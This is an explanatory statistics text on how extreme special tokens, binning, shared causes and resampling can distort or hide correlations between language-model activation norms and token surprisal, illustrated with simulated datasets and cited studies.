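Most of the examples below reuse the earlier made-up case. One token in 128 is special, with a norm 100 standard deviations above average and a surprisal 3 standard deviations above average. Norm and surprisal are unrelated among ordinary tokens, but the Pearson correlation over all tokens is 0.25.

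### Ranks

In this case, Spearman's correlation falls to 0.02 and Kendall's is 0.015. Kendall's correlation is the share of token pairs in which the token with the larger norm also has the higher surprisal, minus the share in which it has the lower surprisal. If a share p of the tokens is special, a fraction 2p(1 − p) of all pairs contains one special and one ordinary token. Special tokens can therefore create a Kendall correlation of at most about 2p(1 − p), compared with 3p(1 − p) for Spearman's.

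When 1% of the tokens are special, these limits are 0.02 and 0.03. At 5% they are 0.10 and 0.14. This fits a result by the statisticians Croux and Dehon, summarised in *Applications of robust estimators of covariance in examination of inter-laboratory study data* (2018). Worst-case outliers had little effect on either coefficient when they made up 1% of the data. At 5% the effects were appreciable, but smaller for Kendall.

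*Mapping Overlaps in Benchmarks through Perplexity in the Wild* (Wu, Bao and colleagues, 2025) uses a variant of Kendall's coefficient to compare 32 models' perplexities on individual tokens with their benchmark scores. There are billions of tokens, too many to inspect each one for outliers. Under this coefficient, a model's extremely high perplexity on a token counts only as the highest of the 32.

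But ranking doesn't guarantee a bounded influence function. The normal-scores correlation replaces each rank with the value a normal distribution would have at that rank. *Fast robust correlation for high-dimensional data* (2017) derives this correlation's influence function from that of the mean, which is unbounded. The quadrant correlation uses only whether each value lies above or below its median, so its influence function is bounded, like the median's. In practice the difference is small for token data, because the highest of 128,000 normal scores is only about 4.3.

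### Log transforms and winsorizing

A log transform shrinks large values, but the result still depends on the distances between values. If ordinary norms average 20 with a standard deviation of 5, a special token 100 standard deviations above average has a norm of 520. On a log scale, it is about 13 standard deviations above average. The false correlation drops only from 0.25 to 0.19, because the size of an extreme value matters little beyond about 11 standard deviations. The transform reduces masking much more effectively. When special tokens have ordinary surprisals, 65% of a true correlation remains with the transform, compared with 11% without it.

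Winsorizing replaces every value above a chosen percentile with the value at that percentile. At the 99th percentile, it moves the special tokens to 2.85 standard deviations above average and reduces the false correlation to 0.06. At the 99.5th percentile, it has no effect, because special tokens make up the top 0.78% of the sample and the cutoff is one of their norms. An analyst who winsorizes therefore needs to know what share of the tokens is extreme.

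### Robust correlations and the dispute over brain data

Small studies that correlate brain measurements with behaviour have a similar problem with outliers, and psychologists have tested several remedies. Pernet, Wilcox and Rousselet (2013), in *Robust Correlation Analyses*, compared Pearson and Spearman with two alternatives. The percentage-bend correlation gives less weight to values far from the median, treating each variable separately. The skipped correlation looks at both variables together:

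1. Find a centre for the cloud of points with a method that outliers hardly affect.
2. Draw a line from the centre through each point, and project all the points onto it.
3. Remove any point that is an outlier along one of these lines.
4. Correlate the remaining points, using a stricter significance threshold to allow for the removal.

In one simulation, 90% of the points came from two unrelated variables and 10% from a group centred six standard deviations above average on both. The Pearson correlation averaged 0.77, Spearman 0.27, percentage-bend 0.28 and skipped Pearson 0.02. The mixture formula gives about 0.76 for Pearson, and 3p(1 − p) with p = 0.1 gives 0.27 for Spearman, so the formulas for special tokens also fit these outliers well. With 250 points, the Spearman and percentage-bend correlations were statistically significant every time.

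The skipped correlation was the only method that worked here, but it is controversial. Schwarzkopf, De Haas and Rees (2012) found in *Better Ways to Improve Standards in Brain-Behavior Correlation Analysis* that it missed real relationships and produced too many false positives. Pernet and colleagues reproduced one of those simulations, with ten points, one of them from a wider distribution. The false-positive rate was 5.1% with their version, 14% with a different outlier rule, and 39% when they deleted outliers and then ran an ordinary test. They suspect that Schwarzkopf and colleagues used the version with the different outlier rule. They agree that the method loses power on normal data, by up to 23 percentage points.

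Ordinary tests give wrong results after such deletions because the rule uses both variables and tends to remove points that don't fit the pattern of the rest. A cutoff on the norm alone avoids this problem. The skipped correlation also projects all the points onto a separate line for each point, so 128,000 tokens would require about 16 billion projections, and an analyst would have to use a subsample. Schwarzkopf and colleagues argue more broadly that a statistical test alone can't determine whether a point is an outlier, because this also depends on what the point is, and their objection applies equally to tokens.

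None of these coefficients corrects for a shared cause. Suppose word rarity has a correlation of 0.6 with both norm and surprisal, which have no other connection. The Pearson correlation between norm and surprisal is then 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and for normal data the Spearman correlation is 0.35. Robust methods don't remove this correlation because it doesn't come from extreme tokens.

### Why binned averages look so convincing

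To bin the data, an analyst sorts the tokens by norm, divides them into groups and plots each group's average surprisal. Averaging removes most of the variation between individual tokens, so the averages correlate much more strongly than the tokens do. For normal data with a correlation of r and m tokens in each bin, the bin averages have a correlation of about

r√V / √[r²V + (1 − r²)/m]

where V is the share of the variance in the norm that lies between bins. For ten bins of equal count, V is 0.96. With 10,000 tokens and r = 0.1, the result depends almost entirely on the number of bins:

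| Bins | Tokens per bin | Correlation of bin averages |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.71 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.30 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.10 |

In every row, the norm accounts for 1% of the variance in surprisal across individual tokens. If the norm and surprisal were unrelated, their averages over ten bins would still have a correlation above 0.5 in absolute value about one time in seven.

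Statisticians have long warned about this. *Common errors in statistical analyses* (2013) lists averaging by quantile as a way to exaggerate a trend. *Further evidence of a longstanding principle of statistics* (2011) quotes Hubert and Wainer, who trace the general problem of correlating group averages back to a 1939 article by Thorndike. The best-known example is in Robinson's *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950), where the correlation between being born in the United States and being able to read was 0.118 across individual Americans but −0.526 across the percentages for whole states.

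Robinson's sign reversal has a different cause from the inflation in the table. Binning by norm exaggerates the correlation but leaves the slope roughly right, because tokens in a bin have similar norms. Robinson's data grouped people by state, a third variable that can have its own relationship with the other two. Averaging norm and surprisal over documents could also reverse the sign, because documents with high average norms could have high average surprisals even if tokens with larger norms were less surprising within each document.

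The position of the bin edges also matters. *Common Misteaks*, a set of online notes on statistics, cites a 2006 article on this by Wainer, Gessaroli and Verdi, *Finding What Is Not There through the Unfortunate Binning of Results*. In a made-up example in Scientific American, four diners with medium plates ate 18, 7, 15 and 4 ounces, and three with large plates ate 13, 11 and 12. The averages are 11 and 12 ounces, so larger plates seem to go with more food. But if the diner who ate 4 ounces had the biggest of the medium plates, lowering the boundary slightly would move that diner into the large group and change the averages to 13.3 and 10, reversing the pattern.

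### Special tokens inside bins

If the range of norms in the running example is divided into ten equal-width bins, all the ordinary tokens fall into the first bin, all the special tokens fall into the last, and the eight in between are empty. The plot then has two points, and their correlation is exactly 1.

Equal-count bins are safer but can still mislead. With 128,000 tokens in ten bins, the top bin holds 1,000 special tokens and 11,800 ordinary ones. Its average surprisal is 0.23 standard deviations above the ordinary average, while the other nine bins are flat. Its average norm is also much larger, so the correlation between average norm and average surprisal across the ten bins is 0.96. Plotting medians instead of means reduces the rise in the top bin to 0.11 standard deviations, and some rise remains because 8% of the bin's tokens are special.

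A plot with all ten points makes the problem fairly easy to spot, since a relationship across ordinary tokens would also appear in the lower bins. More bins make it clearer. With 128 equal-count bins, the last bin holds only special tokens, and the plot is flat across the other 127.

Binning is most useful for seeing the shape of a relationship, such as a rise that levels off, which you can't see from a single coefficient. *On Binscatter* (2019) gives a method for choosing the number of bins from the data, and *Binscatter Regressions* (2019) describes software that adds confidence bands and tests of shape.

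*On Binscatter* also criticises the common practice of removing the effect of control variables from both measurements and then binning what is left. Two tokens with the same leftover norm can have very different actual norms, so this method blurs a sharp change at a particular norm. The paper proposes an adjustment that avoids this problem.

An analyst can also bin tokens by a suspected shared cause and look for a relationship within each bin. In the example with rare words, if the analyst divides tokens into ten frequency bins with equal counts, the correlation drops from 0.36 to 0.003 in the middle bins but only to 0.09 in the highest and lowest, which cover a wider range of frequencies. So a weak relationship that appears only in the outer bins may still come from frequency.

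### Controlling for frequency and position

Partial correlation removes the linear effect of a third variable z from both measurements:

r_xy·z = (r_xy − r_xz r_yz) / √[(1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²)]

With the example's correlations of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.36, the numerator is 0.36 − 0.36, so the partial correlation is correctly zero. Adding the usual special tokens, with average frequency and extreme norms, reduces the correlation between norm and frequency from 0.6 to 0.07. The formula then subtracts almost nothing and gives a partial correlation of 0.31, slightly higher than the plain correlation of 0.29. An analyst therefore has to deal with extreme tokens before controlling for any variable.

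Regression extends the idea to several control variables. *TokEval* (Meister, 2026) used mixed-effects regression to separate properties of tokenizers that tend to vary together. For token data, adding a yes-or-no variable that marks the special tokens removes the average gap between the groups, but the special tokens can still dominate the remaining variation. In Llama 2 7B, the extreme values have a standard deviation of 141. If ordinary norms have a standard deviation of 5 and one token in 128 is extreme, the extreme tokens still supply 86% of the remaining variance in the norm. Dropping the special tokens, or fitting a separate slope for them, avoids this.

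Within-position analysis compares only tokens at the same position in different texts. It works perfectly in the running example because every special token is at position 0 and the other 127 positions show no relationship. It fails when extreme tokens occur at varying positions, as they do in Qwen 2.5 7B.

A more controlled version keeps the word constant. In *StructuralCost*, Nusbaumer, de-Dios-Flores and colleagues (2026) measured reading times at the same main verb after different subjects. The average time was 490 milliseconds when the verb directly followed "The violinist", and 583 when "that the conductor followed" came in between. The language models' surprisals fitted reading times well overall but underestimated this slowdown. The good overall fit must therefore come partly from differences between words, such as length and frequency.

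Within-document analysis subtracts each document's average or correlates each document separately, which removes differences in topic and difficulty between documents. Wu and colleagues similarly standardized each model's perplexities separately, because weak models have high perplexity on almost everything. But within-document analysis doesn't remove the effect of a special token that occurs in every document. In the running case, the correlation within each 128-token text is about 0.25.

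Analysts can also drop positions where a variable's value is fixed by construction, as the norm is at the BOS token. He, Homan and Hinzen (2026) did this in *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics*, where they asked how the number of unresolved grammatical links affects where listeners hear a boundary. That number is always zero at the end of the largest grammatical units, so they repeated the analysis without those positions, and the relationship remained.

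Next-token entropy can also serve as a check. If the model's probabilities are accurate, an activation recorded before a word should predict the entropy at least as well as it predicts the word's surprisal. Delisle and Tan found the reverse in Llama 3.1 8B, with an R² of 0.024 for entropy and 0.318 for surprisal. If the BOS token causes both results, its entropy would be only about 1.4 standard deviations above average, while its surprisal would be about six above. The model would then be assigning high probability to the wrong kind of opening after the BOS token, rather than being extremely uncertain.

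### Baselines

Special tokens and position make good baselines. In *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) studied a method that describes a model's activation at each token in plain English. They tried to predict which tokens' descriptions would mention a threat, such as a malicious instruction hidden in the text. They tested 13 measurements, including surprisal, attention to the first four tokens and the norm. They also trained a baseline that used only each token's position and its place in the chat format. The baseline beat the best single measurement in 12 of 14 combinations of model and dataset. Without that comparison, a significant correlation with the norm would have looked impressive.

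Comparing a measurement with random directions tests whether a result is specific to that measurement. In Llama, random directions predicted surprisal just as well as the norm did, because nearly all of them picked up PC1. Comparing them with random directions at right angles to PC1 can also reveal masking. In Qwen 2.5 7B, Delisle and Tan's better random directions predicted a token's log frequency with an R² of 0.001, compared with 0.048 for directions at right angles to PC1. In Pythia 1.4B, the R² rose from 0.048 to 0.088. But a random direction can do as well as the chosen one even when extreme tokens aren't responsible, because many directions may carry the same information.

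An untrained model shows what the architecture and the text produce without learning. In Delisle and Tan's untrained copies of Pythia 160M, PC1's share of the variance stayed low at every layer, whereas in the trained model it rose from 5% in the embeddings to 93% after layer 3 and fell back to 6% after the final normalisation. Comparison with an untrained model can't reveal that extreme tokens caused a correlation, because the extreme values are a product of training. The correlation would appear only in the trained model, so it would look like something the model had learned about language.

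Shuffling is another common control. Torrielli and colleagues shuffled their labels between positions, which should reduce any measurement to chance and so catches mistakes in the code. A more informative control for correlations with the norm is to shuffle surprisals only among tokens at the same position in different texts. This breaks the link between each token's norm and its surprisal but keeps every first position paired with a first word. In the running example, the correlation would still be 0.25 after this shuffle, so the original result can't be evidence of a link within individual texts.

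### Rescaling the activations

Dividing each norm by the median norm, as Torrielli and colleagues did, makes layers and models easier to compare. Within one layer, it leaves the special tokens just as extreme relative to the other tokens and changes neither the Pearson nor the Spearman correlation, because every value is divided by the same number.

Standardizing each coordinate of the residual stream before computing the norm has a bigger effect. Suppose a model has 4,096 coordinates and its special tokens are extreme in only two. After standardization, each of those two values is about 11 standard deviations above average, the maximum when one token in 128 is extreme. If the other coordinates are ordinary, the special token's norm is about 66, compared with 64 for an ordinary token. Standardization therefore almost eliminates the extreme norm and the dominance of any outlier dimension.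 However, it also shrinks ordinary tokens' differences in those two coordinates to almost nothing, and the norm now measures how unusual a vector is across all its coordinates instead of how long it is.

### Resampling documents

Tokens in one document share a topic, an author and much of their context, so 128,000 tokens contain less information than 128,000 independent observations. A document bootstrap accounts for this by resampling whole documents. The analyst draws as many documents as the sample contains, with replacement, and recomputes the correlation on all their tokens. After repeating this a few hundred or thousand times, the analyst reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

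Delisle and Tan resampled 87 articles 200 times to get a confidence interval for the rank correlation between PC1 and frequency in Pythia 1.4B. Excluding the first position, the interval was 0.022 wide, compared with about 0.012 if the roughly 65,000 tokens were independent. In this analysis, the tokens therefore gave only about as much precision as a quarter as many independent ones.

A bootstrap doesn't correct for special tokens, because every document it resamples contains them. In the running case, it gives an interval of about 0.249 to 0.259 for a correlation that should be zero. Pernet and colleagues give a starker example, using an eleven-point textbook dataset in which one point creates the whole correlation. Their bootstrap interval for the Pearson correlation was 0.75 to 0.95. The correlation is undefined in resamples without that point, so their program included it in every resample.

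The bootstrap is more useful when extreme tokens are rare. If only one document out of 87 contains an extreme token, about 63% of the resamples include that document. The results then form two or more separate clusters, which are visible in a histogram but not in a confidence interval.

### Leaving out one group at a time

Leaving out one document at a time shows whether a single corrupted or unusual text drives the correlation, but like the bootstrap, it misses distortion from special tokens that appear in every document. Leaving out one type of token at a time is usually more informative.

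In *Target-Token Asymmetry Can Masquerade as Depth Specialization*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) disturbed the early or late layers of three models and measured how much worse the models predicted maths solutions and Wikipedia text. Compared with disturbing the late layers, disturbing the early ones seemed to harm maths more than Wikipedia, as if the early layers specialised in maths. They then repeated the comparison without whitespace-only tokens.

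| Model | All tokens | Whitespace only | Without whitespace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | +0.025 | +0.518 | −0.025 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +0.043 | +0.822 | −0.033 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +0.042 | +0.716 | −0.013 |

The sign changed in all three models when whitespace was excluded, although whitespace makes up only 8% to 10% of the tokens to predict in the maths text and about 3% in Wikipedia. Resampling the text sequences gave intervals that excluded zero both with and without whitespace, so more data would not have revealed the problem. Agreement between the models didn't rule out the problem either, because all three were run on the same two kinds of text. Whitespace can dominate an average here because the models respond to it differently than to other tokens, even though its norm isn't extreme.

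Removing one token type at a time can fail to reveal the distortion when two types have extreme values. Suppose each text in the running case also has a full stop with the same extreme norm as the BOS token, followed by a word whose surprisal is 1.5 standard deviations above average. The correlation is 0.27 with all tokens included, 0.25 without the full stops, 0.13 without the BOS tokens and zero without both. An analyst who removed only one type at a time would conclude that the correlation is weaker without BOS tokens but still present.

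Leaving out one model at a time matters when each data point is a model, because such samples are small. Li and colleagues tested two correlations based on only 11 model-text combinations by leaving out each tokenizer family and each pair of texts in turn. Torrielli and colleagues chose their best measurement without one model and then tested it on that model, which also checks whether the choice of measurement generalises.

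### A worked check on simulated tokens

The four simulated datasets below show how the main checks behave together. Each has 1,000 documents of 128 tokens, and the first token of each document is special, with a norm 100 standard deviations above average. Values for ordinary tokens are normally distributed. In the first dataset, norm and surprisal are unrelated among ordinary tokens. In the second and third, they have a real correlation of 0.3. In the fourth, they are related only through word rarity, which has a correlation of 0.6 with each. The special tokens' surprisal is average in the second dataset and three standard deviations above average in the others.

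The table gives theoretical values, and a single simulation would differ from them by a few hundredths at most. The last column gives the median surprisal, in standard deviations, in the lowest and highest of ten equal-count bins of the norm.

| Dataset | Pearson, all tokens | Document bootstrap | Pearson, special tokens dropped | Spearman, all tokens | Bin medians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No relationship | 0.25 | 0.25 to 0.26 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00, 0.11 |
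| 2. Real, special tokens average | 0.03 | 0.03 to 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.28 | −0.53, 0.50 |
| 3. Real, special tokens surprising | 0.29 | 0.28 to 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.30 | −0.53, 0.64 |
| 4. Word rarity only | 0.29 | 0.29 to 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.36 | −0.63, 0.74 |

In the first dataset, the Pearson correlation vanishes without the special tokens, Spearman is close to zero and the bin medians are flat until the last bin, which all points to a false correlation. In the second dataset, the Pearson correlation is near zero but every other check shows a clear relationship, so the special tokens are masking a real correlation. The bootstrap interval is narrow in both cases and doesn't reveal the problem.

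Dropping the special tokens barely changes the Pearson correlation in the third dataset, but only by coincidence, because these tokens mask most of the real correlation and add a false one of nearly the same size. The agreement between Spearman and Pearson without special tokens is better evidence that the relationship is real than the agreement between the two Pearson values.

The fourth dataset passes the same checks as the third and has an even stronger correlation, although its norm and surprisal are not directly connected. Only controlling for word rarity distinguishes the two datasets. With the special tokens removed, the partial correlation is zero in the fourth dataset, while in the third it would stay at 0.30 if rarity played no part.

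If Pearson stays at 0.25 after the exclusion while Spearman is still 0.02, the exclusion rule most likely missed some extreme tokens, and sorting the remaining norms should reveal them. If the sorted norms have no gap and no extreme values, the relationship may be curved or limited to the tokens with the largest norms, and the bin medians should show which.
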